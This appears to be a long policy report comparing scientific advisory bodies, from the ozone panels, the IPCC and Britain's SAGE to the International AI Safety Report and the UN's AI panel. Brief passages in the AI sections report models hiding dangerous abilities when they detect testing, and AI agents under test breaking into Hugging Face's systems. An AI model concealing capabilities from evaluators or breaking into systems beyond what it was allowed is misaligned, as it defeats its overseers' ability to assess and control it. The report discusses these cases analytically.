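Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the panel's scientific assessments. In the 2022 assessment, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later estimate for the Antarctic, the 2070s.

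The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The American ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributed its size to unusual weather. A NASA scientist calculated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

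Atmospheric measurements also help expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, also exceed what countries report, and the gap remains unexplained. In November 2026 governments asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

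### The IPCC's slower procedure

Governments have much more control over what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes. WMO and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. The assessment that ended in 2023 took nearly eight years and more than 700 authors. The volume on physical science alone had 234 authors, who dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

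Governments approve the outline of each volume and nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. The authors then take a short summary for policymakers to a meeting where delegates must agree on every line. The authors can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support, but they cannot make delegates accept a sentence. In 2014 delegates removed figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary. The material stayed in the longer report, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line.

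Hundreds of scientists also write and review the ozone assessment, but governments do not approve its summary line by line. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) records a final authors' meeting in Geneva from 20 to 24 July 2026. Under NOAA's published schedule, outside reviewers would read the second draft in late April. The summary would be ready in September, in time for the November meeting of governments, and the full report was due at the end of December.

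The IPCC's procedure has the advantage that a government cannot easily disown a sentence it has approved, which helps negotiators from other countries who want to quote it. However, the procedure takes time and sometimes makes the text less blunt. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names both the IPCC and the ozone scientists' panel as similar to the AI commission it proposes, although the two bodies give governments very different power over the text.

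### How much credit the panels deserve

The panels did not yet exist when governments signed the treaty, so they cannot explain why it was signed. They more plausibly contributed to the tightening that followed. Within a year of the panels' first reports, governments went from agreeing to halve CFC use to agreeing to end it, although several other things made that easier.

Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them, days after a scientific review organised by NASA had found that the ozone layer was already thinning. The findings helped persuade DuPont, but the treaty's own panels had not yet begun their work. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, and it could accept a worldwide ban more easily than an American one that left foreign rivals free to undercut it.

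Governments could also use penalties and money to get countries to join and comply. Countries in the treaty may not trade controlled substances with countries outside it, so a government that stayed out risked losing its supplies. In 2025 the parties suspended a member's rights for the first time, barring trade with North Korea in hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an older group of refrigerants. China and India joined only after the other governments had agreed to create the fund to help with compliance costs, which a panel could estimate but not pay.

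Methyl bromide is a rough test of these explanations, because it came under the same treaty, with similar panels, trade rules and funding. Yet developed countries were still using it more than ten years after their deadline. The main differences were that thousands of growers depended on it and that a substitute that worked on one farm could fail on another. This suggests that the structure of the industry and the quality of the substitutes mattered more than the advice. Climate change supports this conclusion, since the IPCC's assessments are at least as thorough as the ozone panels' but emissions come from almost every part of the economy.

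But the experts themselves had helped to supply the substitutes. Engineers showed that water could clean circuit boards, which made a faster ban possible, and they also reported that it was possible. Without the panels, governments would probably still have phased out CFCs eventually, because so few companies made them, but they would have had less reason to believe in 1990 that ten years was enough.

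## SAGE: scientific advice in a British emergency

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises British ministers in emergencies, when they may want an answer the same week. The ozone panels, by contrast, have about a year to prepare for each review of the treaty. SAGE exists only while an emergency lasts. It has advised on swine flu in 2009, volcanic ash in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and the Salisbury nerve agent attack in 2018. For Covid-19 it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, a far longer period than anyone had planned for.

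In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on government decision-making during the pandemic. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, its chair, Hallett (2025), concluded that SAGE had worked well and needed no fundamental change. Yet in its press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the inquiry called the response of Britain's four governments often "too little, too late". If both judgments are right, good advice was not enough, and the dates in early 2020 help explain why.

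### How SAGE is assembled

Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE. COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is the group of ministers and officials that directs the response to a major emergency. If a danger is growing but COBR has not yet met, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser can call a "precautionary" SAGE. The adviser usually chairs the meetings, and the Chief Medical Officer for England may co-chair in a health emergency. These procedures cover any civil emergency, though none of the past activations the guidance lists concerned AI.

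SAGE has no permanent members. For a risk that officials have foreseen, the responsible department should already have a list of likely experts. Otherwise the secretariat, which the Government Office for Science provides, has to find them after the emergency begins. It is supposed to choose the most suitable people rather than the easiest to reach. These participants debate the evidence, while observers from government departments listen, ask occasional questions and report back.

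Subgroups do much of the detailed work. During the pandemic the most important was SPI-M-O, where teams from several universities compared their models of the epidemic. Another, SPI-B, advised on behaviour. Someone from each subgroup brings its findings to SAGE, where participants discuss them alongside other evidence. The secretariat then writes minutes in the form of a consensus statement, the chairs approve them, and officials circulate them across government. The chief scientific adviser usually explains the advice to ministers in person. SAGE advises only on science, and the Treasury remains responsible for economic advice.

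### January to March 2020

Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, held a precautionary meeting on 22 January 2020. He and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, had invited people who knew about epidemic modelling and had worked on emergencies such as Ebola. Most requests for advice came from the Cabinet Office unit that served COBR. Officials needed to know how fast the virus was spreading, how many people it might kill, and how much difference measures such as closing schools would make.

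The UK government's technical report *Chapter 5* describes the modellers' early evidence as sparse and messy. They especially needed to know the doubling time, the number of days in which cases double, and for much of March they thought it was about five or six days.

On 3 March, teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reportedly gave SAGE separate estimates that about 250,000 people could die even with the measures then planned. A week later Neil Ferguson of Imperial emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street, because he wanted the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to see it. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he would not have done this if he had thought his views were reaching the government properly through SAGE.

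According to the BBC's account of the Inquiry's report, the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, and the advisers did not know how far it had spread. The next day SAGE's participants concluded that Britain had more cases than they had believed, because the data reaching the modellers were five to seven days old. On 16 March they advised ministers to introduce more social distancing as soon as possible. That day Johnson asked the public to avoid non-essential contact.

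SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19*, written on 20 March 2020, reported that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. The modellers thought London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if ministers took further measures that day, because any measure would take two or three weeks to reduce admissions. On the evening of 23 March, Johnson ordered the country to stay at home.

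Vallance told the Inquiry that the estimate had fallen to three days in mid-March. James Annan, a climate scientist, disputed this in a letter posted on his blog, julesandjames (2023), and argued in another post there that SAGE's minutes date the correction to 23 March. The modellers had put a shorter estimate in a paper by 20 March. Vallance may well have suspected the shorter figure sooner, but officials who relied on the minutes would not have known. Ministers therefore took about a week to order a lockdown if Vallance's date is right, three days if counted from the modellers' paper, and less than a day if Annan is right.

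The error mattered because epidemics grow exponentially. In two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every five days becomes seven times as large, and one that doubles every three days becomes 25 times as large. A minister who expected the slower growth might reasonably have waited a few days for better data.

### Where the time went

Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said that reaching a consensus caused a delay of no more than two days. Old data caused a longer delay, and the wrong doubling time made the situation look less urgent for longer still. The BBC reports that Vallance also acknowledged the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer, which had been the plan until mid-March.

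Ministers caused another delay by not giving the scientists clear objectives or telling them which options to rule out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to examine a lockdown in detail because he did not know whether such radical measures were "politically acceptable". The scientists guessed what ministers would accept, and they were wrong. This was probably the easiest delay to avoid, since a minister could have asked in February what a lockdown would do.

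Questions to the subgroups were also often too vague to answer or too detailed for the available evidence. James Rubin and Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, described receiving badly framed requests, and the scientists often had to rewrite a question before they could start on it.

Some of the delay came after the advice was given. The estimates of 3 March seem to have had little effect on ministers until the weekend of 14 and 15 March. Then, just as the decisions became most urgent, the government set up new ministerial committees. Vallance still briefed Downing Street directly, but until May he found it less clear how scientific advice was reaching those committees.

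Fosse 107's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of COVID pandemic threat* reports that the Inquiry cited modelling that put first-wave deaths in England 23,000 lower if a mandatory lockdown had begun a week earlier. Scientists and ministers shared responsibility for the delay. SAGE's written advice on 16 March called for more distancing, but not for a legal order to stay at home, and the BBC reports that the Inquiry also thought Whitty had been wrong to want to wait.

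By the autumn of 2020 the scientists had much better data, and most of the delay was the government's. On 21 September SAGE included a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown, among the measures it wanted ministers to consider introducing immediately. Johnson announced a second lockdown for England 40 days later, on 31 October. Ministers were entitled to weigh the economic damage, but they had no proper estimate of it. Hallett describes a Treasury briefing from September that called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" without analysing the cost of letting infections rise.

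Vallance wrote in his diary that July that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Even when scientists deliver their advice quickly, a minister who does not grasp exponential growth will find it hard to see why a few days matter.

### One view from many experts

A 2010 review of the swine flu response recommended that ministers receive a single rounded account of the science, and SAGE then adopted its consensus statements. TEAP, the ozone treaty's technology panel, also works by consensus but must report minority views, whereas SAGE's minutes left them out.

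Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought this gave policymakers too few options and could make a majority opinion look unanimous. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had attended no SAGE meetings, so he knew the subgroups better than the main discussion. Whitty accepted that the minutes had this potential weakness, but said that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers. Those descriptions reached only people who attended the briefings or saw a record of them.

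Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, made the best case for consensus. He argued that if ministers heard conflicting opinions, they would ask the chief advisers whom to believe, and a decision for the whole country would then rest on one person's view. Hallett largely agreed. She wanted future minutes to record how confident the experts were and why they were uncertain, and to give ministers a range of options. Under the 2024 guidance, SAGE is already supposed to explain the degree of consensus and the sources of disagreement. Doing so would meet much of Woolhouse's objection and take little time.

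A consensus also reflects only the views of the group that reaches it. Vallance admitted tending to appoint people who were already "known". Leon Danon, another modeller, thought that the teams from Imperial and the London School dominated SPI-M-O and that a broader group would have given sounder advice. Whitty replied that an "impossibly large" group would have had less chance to debate the science. Hallett recommended a register of experts from across the United Kingdom, refreshed through open calls, so that officials could search widely before an emergency began. The UK government (2026) answered that a register already existed and promised to improve it, but described open calls only as a longer-term ambition.

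Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complained that the Inquiry had not asked why the advisers accepted faulty assumptions. The question is fair, but Heneghan's own experience shows that dissenters could get a hearing. He was one of several people Johnson invited to a meeting on 20 September 2020, the day before SAGE's advice on a circuit breaker.

SAGE had no economists. Its remit excluded the economic effects of restrictions, and no similar group studied them. When the pandemic began, the Treasury had no model of how one would affect the economy, and its chief economist said that officials never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. Adding economists to SAGE might have helped, but it would also have drawn the scientists further into weighing lives against jobs, which was the ministers' responsibility.

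More than 350 scientists took part, most of them unpaid and with other jobs. Departments often bypassed the main committee and sent requests straight to the subgroups. Catherine Noakes, who led the work on how the virus spread in buildings and other environments, described "almost impossible timescales". Rubin said the scientists' work seemed to "disappear into a black hole". From the summer of 2020 officials sorted and tracked requests centrally, but the scientists still seldom heard what became of their work.

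By January 2021 the government was paying lump sums to the universities most affected, according to the UK government's *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2021). JASON's members, by contrast, receive a daily fee. In its 2026 response the government promised to revise SAGE participants' terms by 2027 and to issue guidance on when employers may receive compensation. Without such payments, experts can serve through a long emergency more easily if their universities can spare them.

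### Secret members and political observers

At first the government published neither the names of SAGE's participants nor its minutes. It had previously released papers only after a crisis was over, and officials worried about security and about exposing options that ministers were still considering. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to Professor Chris Whitty, Chief Medical Officer* (2020) shows that the committee's chair wrote to Whitty about the membership on 30 March 2020. Outsiders could not tell which fields of expertise SAGE lacked or check its evidence, while ministers kept telling the public they were "following the science".

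Vallance arranged for the first papers to come out on 20 March. The names of participants who consented followed on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May. Whitty thought scientific advice should normally be public, but he was more cautious about names. Some participants later suffered abuse and threats, and he feared that good scientists might refuse to serve. The risk of abuse is a strong reason to let individuals stay anonymous, but a poor one for withholding the papers.

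The government now says it will "endeavour" to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but it reserves the right to withhold advice whose release might cause harm. In a fast-moving emergency that exception could cover almost anything, so the promise is weaker than Hallett's recommendation to publish promptly by default.

In April 2020 journalists revealed that Warner and Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. David King, who had held Vallance's post in the 2000s, objected that scientific advice should be free of political influence. The government replied that the two men were not members and had gone to the meetings to understand the debate. An adviser who hears the scientists debate can tell a prime minister how uncertain they are, which was often unclear from the minutes. But scientists may be less willing to pursue an unwelcome option while the prime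 minister's closest aide is listening.

Hallett thought it useful for officials to observe, provided nobody treated their reports as a substitute for the written advice. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended, and the scientists gained a better idea of "what could be conceivable policy". That knowledge would have helped Edmunds and his colleagues in March 2020. Written questions from ministers, which outsiders could later read, would have been a safer way to provide it than a political adviser's remarks.

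### Independent SAGE

King responded to the secrecy by assembling a rival group, Independent SAGE, in the spring of 2020. Its members discussed the evidence in public and published their advice. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist who was a member and also advised the government through SPI-B, told the Inquiry that the secrecy was the main reason for creating the group. Hallett considered Independent SAGE one of the most visible sources of outside challenge to the government's advice.

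Independent SAGE's name was a problem because listeners could easily mistake its statements for official advice, or assume that the official SAGE was not independent. SAGE left policy to ministers, while Independent SAGE campaigned for a policy of eliminating the virus from the country. Its members were what Pielke calls issue advocates. They were open about it, which he considers legitimate, but the shared name made it harder to see that the two groups had different roles.

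Supporters can reasonably say that Independent SAGE added to the pressure for openness. It cannot take all the credit, since the first official papers came out on 20 March, before King's group held its first public meeting. Research Professional News' *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid* reported that members of Independent SAGE, which was set up to challenge SAGE, were still meeting in September 2022, seven months after the government stood SAGE down.

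## International scientific panels on AI

SAGE advised one government, whose ministers had to make decisions within days. Two newer groups of scientists write about AI for dozens of governments, none of which has to act on what it reads. One group produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which began as a British project. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has led both editions of the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

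### The International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending wanted a common account of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the report. The UK government's project notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), dates an interim version to May 2024 and the first full edition to January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026. Because the field can change substantially within a year, two short updates came out between editions, one in October 2025 mainly on AI capabilities and one in November 2025 on safeguards.

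The chair has unusual control over the report. Kahl (2026) notes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Bengio, the chair, had authority over its scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and government nominees, senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on a draft. The writers decided which comments to adopt, so nominees could not hold up a sentence until it changed, as IPCC delegates can. This makes the text quicker to write and harder to weaken, but also easier for a government to disown. Bengio and colleagues include a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it.

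The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, along with the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN. The list includes China but not the United States, although researchers at American universities helped write the report and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

Under the British government's published procedures, the writers should say where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should work towards consensus but can note dissenting views if differences remain. This approach to disagreement falls somewhere between those of SAGE and the ozone treaty's technology panel.

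Bengio and colleagues consider three paths for AI progress through 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy run short. It could also continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. For the 2026 edition, they added more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The range reflects real uncertainty, but it is so wide that ministers could cite it to support planning for either a plateau or explosive progress.

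The International AI Safety Report also narrowed its scope. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The edition published a year later omits these and covers only risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to leave the wider questions to the UN panel. It groups these risks into malicious use (such as scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including systems that escape human control), and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs.

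### The evidence dilemma

Companies, like officials, can face the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon, though the tests had not shown that they would. Withholding the models could have needlessly denied people a useful product, while releasing them could have helped someone build such a weapon. The companies released them with extra safeguards, a choice that was largely theirs because most such precautions were voluntary.

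More research can reduce the dilemma, but someone must still decide how much risk to accept until the answer is known. That decision depends on values as well as evidence, and Bengio and colleagues leave it to officials. Because they don't recommend policies, scientists nominated by China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia can advise on the same text even if their governments would never agree on a law. But ministers who read about the available safeguards must still work out for themselves whether to require any of them.

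One partial solution is an "if-then" commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a test reveals a particular ability. Having the debate before the evidence arrives saves time afterwards. However, someone has to choose the threshold for acting, and a group that makes no recommendations cannot do so.

### How the UN panel came about

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that its members spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions and concluded that the discussions needed a sounder factual basis. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a forum where every government could discuss AI.

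Governments included the panel and the forum in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of September 2024, and created both by consensus on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. Unlike the advisory body, which gave Guterres policy advice and then disbanded, the new panel is permanent and gives no policy advice. According to the *FAQ* of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, members must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They may also write shorter briefs on subjects of their choice and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

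The resolution did not say how the panel would get its rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed operating principles. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments had also been unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, and wanted to draw on other UN agencies with expertise in AI. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and cultural agencies.

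An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. UN bodies reviewed them, and Guterres recommended a list of 40 people to the General Assembly. The selection criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for candidates governments had nominated. The list had 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people from any country. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

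The consensus of August had broken down by February, when the General Assembly approved the list of appointees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The American delegate complained that the selection was not transparent and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Euronews (2026) also reported the objection that the panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". The panel cannot set or enforce rules, so governments cede no authority to it. The complaint about transparency was stronger, and critics with quite different politics later made a similar one.

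Other governments had their own views on what would make the panel legitimate. The Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Britain stressed independence and rigour, while China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue". Iran asked the panel to listen to developing countries. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine's delegate said that the expert Russia had nominated was close to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

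### What the preliminary report concludes

The members held their first meeting on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They released a preliminary report on 1 July. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres said they had produced it "in record time". A full report is due in 2027.

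The main conclusion of the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. The best models' scores on a test of doctoral-level science questions rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. By one study's estimate, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish has doubled every four to seven months. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it found growing evidence that such systems already break instructions.

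The members then list several reasons to distrust test scores, including the scores they had just cited. A model may have memorised published answers during training, which inflates its score. It may also recognise that it is being tested and hide a dangerous ability, which lowers its score on that test. These errors affect different kinds of test, so they do not cancel out, and a government could overestimate how useful a model is while underestimating how dangerous it is.

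Much of the rest concerns who controls AI. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable models. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The members also point out that access to AI does not guarantee that a country benefits from it. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved the sight of thousands partly because clinics already existed to treat them.

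The panel's members are cautious about jobs, where the evidence conflicts. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members take this as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. This is one of the better passages because it presents two conflicting findings and offers a reason for the difference.

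The report is less clear about how confident the panel is in its findings. IPCC reports label findings with terms such as "high confidence", based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. The UN panel's executive summary has no such scale. It warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean that this is likely or very unlikely. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous" here). No member has to endorse every point, and readers cannot tell which points some members doubted.

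In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report falls short of the panel's mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. They also think the report's claims about AI's abilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, although the report warns against letting developers assess their own systems. Both objections seem right. The second is hard to address because nobody else has comparable data, but the panel could have marked which findings depend on this evidence.

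### What it leaves out

The largest omission is military AI, which the panel's mandate excludes. Governments found it easier to agree on a panel that would not examine their weapons. Yet Guterres said in November that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, and called this "an extremely dangerous development". Military and civilian AI are also hard to separate, because a bank and an army can use the same model to look for software flaws.

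The members say that they do not cover every risk and opportunity or rank the ones they cover. They promise to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but they come close to prescribing when they write that investment in neglected languages and cultures is needed, or that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help". In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the questions are political anyway. In his view, the panel warns that a few companies hold too much power but encourages poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, which would require more investment from the same companies. The members acknowledge that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over them, and they mention open models and coalitions of countries as alternatives. They don't say whether a poorer country should wait until one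 of these is available.

Another critic thinks the report has too little in it about people. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares its definition of AI with earlier official ones and finds that it links designers and developers less closely to the systems they build. This matters if lawmakers copy the definition. The criticism goes too far as a judgment on the whole report, because the members also write that private firms decide internally on training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage attributing harm to design and deployment.

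The co-chairs and Guterres were less restrained than the panel's report. In the launch statement from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. Guterres told governments "Do not wait", which is one answer to the evidence dilemma that the panel had just described but not resolved. A Secretary-General is free to say so, but even before reading the report, a delegate who already suspected the panel of having a policy would have found some support for that suspicion in these remarks.

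Governments received the panel's report, which covers seven fields, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. That gave ministries very little time to read it, let alone consult their own experts. More than 30 panel members were due to attend the Dialogue and answer questions. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Its next session is in New York in 2027.

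### Money and conflicts of interest

Guterres called the UN's scientific panel on AI "fully independent". Its members serve as individuals, and the UN says it does not review or approve their findings. The panel is therefore freer from governments than the IPCC is when it writes its summaries, although governments chose the members from a list Guterres drew up.

The panel's independence from companies is harder to show. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, identifies one member, Joëlle Barral, as a research leader at Google DeepMind and another, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, as a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. The panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in July that the panel had not published the funding amounts, any conditions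 attached to them, or the members' declarations of interest, but said this was not evidence of capture.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when the British outlet Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it has assessed, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper raised them.

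The UN's rules allow for conflicts of interest, and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create one. Kahl reports that officials assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and, where necessary, agreed on remedies such as recusal from work on a particular subject. He regards this as good practice. If his account is right, the UN's acknowledgement could simply mean that the process had identified conflicts, as intended. But outsiders cannot check this, because they cannot see what each member declared or which chapters they stepped aside from. The ozone treaty's technology panel has much more detailed public rules.

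Different ties can also bias members in different ways. A member paid by a developer has an obvious reason to go easy on the industry. The incentive is weaker and less predictable for a member whose research depends on a donor who also backed a developer. Some donors have funded AI research because they fear AI, so their money could lead a scientist to overstate a danger as easily as to play it down. Publishing the declarations would let readers judge each case and would do the panel little harm beyond some embarrassment.

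Kahl focuses on Bengio's many appointments. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to support the safety report. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund has awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The board has no role in choosing grants, and the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has shown that it considered his roles together. When members of the House of Lords asked about conflicts, ministers confirmed that officials had assessed the Mila contract but did not say what interests the fund's advisers had declared.

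### How the two groups compare

Both groups work fast by the standards of the IPCC, and the UN panel has shown that it can work faster still. In July, it became public that AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) said that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

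In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the brief treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. The panel's summary does call neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but the panel considers it a graver concern that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The criticism is therefore stronger as an objection to the brief's emphasis than as a claim that it left something out. The panel chose the subject itself and published an unedited text within weeks, so it had less chance to hear such objections beforehand.

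The UN panel has broader political support, because every member state receives its work and 117 voted for its members. A smaller group of countries backs the safety report. Neither appears to have the formal support of the current government of the United States, where companies train many of the most capable models. Two American and two Chinese scientists sit on the UN panel, but they serve in a personal capacity. The panel's future looks more secure, because its members' terms run until 2029, whereas Kahl found no public record that Bengio's appointment to the safety report was renewed after March 2026.

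Neither the group behind the safety report nor the UN panel can make a company hand over data. Companies that review the safety report can correct a mistake about their own models without revealing anything new. The UN panel mainly reviews existing research, and its members at Google DeepMind and Microsoft presumably know things they are not allowed to share. The panel notes that even government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. Some newer methods for finding signs of dishonesty rely on a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model without deeper access.

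The UN panel's September brief depended on disclosures by OpenAI and outside investigators, without which the panel would have had little to assess. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reports the panel's finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published the same figures in August.

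The two groups also overlap. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report. Agreement between the two texts, such as their similar descriptions of the evidence dilemma, is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people had reached it.

### Signs of influence

There is little public evidence that either group has changed a government or company decision. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. But many leading developers had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, months before the first full edition of the safety report. The report's clearest effect so far may be on the UN panel, which uses some of the same concepts and has taken over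 the topics the report dropped.

Guterres has made more use of the UN panel than any other official. After the September brief, he backed its findings and urged governments to create an international body to set standards for AI. Two days after the brief, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados in November, asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

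The panel's work may have helped Guterres make that case, but he did not need persuading, since he had convened the advisory body that proposed the panel. Better evidence of the reports' influence would be a government that changed its position and cited one of them as a reason. The UN panel's first report is five months old, so it is early to expect that of the panel, though the safety report has had nearly two years. In dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Guterres asks governments only to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get them to agree.

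## Expert groups with a route into AI law

Three other expert groups had a clearer path into law than the UN panel or the *International AI Safety Report*. An American commission sent Congress recommendations that its staff had already drafted as legislation. A working group in California wrote for a governor who had just vetoed an AI bill. The European Union's scientific panel can vote to send regulators a formal warning about a particular model.

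### The National Security Commission on AI

On 13 August 2018, Donald Trump signed the defence act that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018), Congress wanted a broad review of AI, with recommendations, within six months. Congress later gave the commission more time, and it delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

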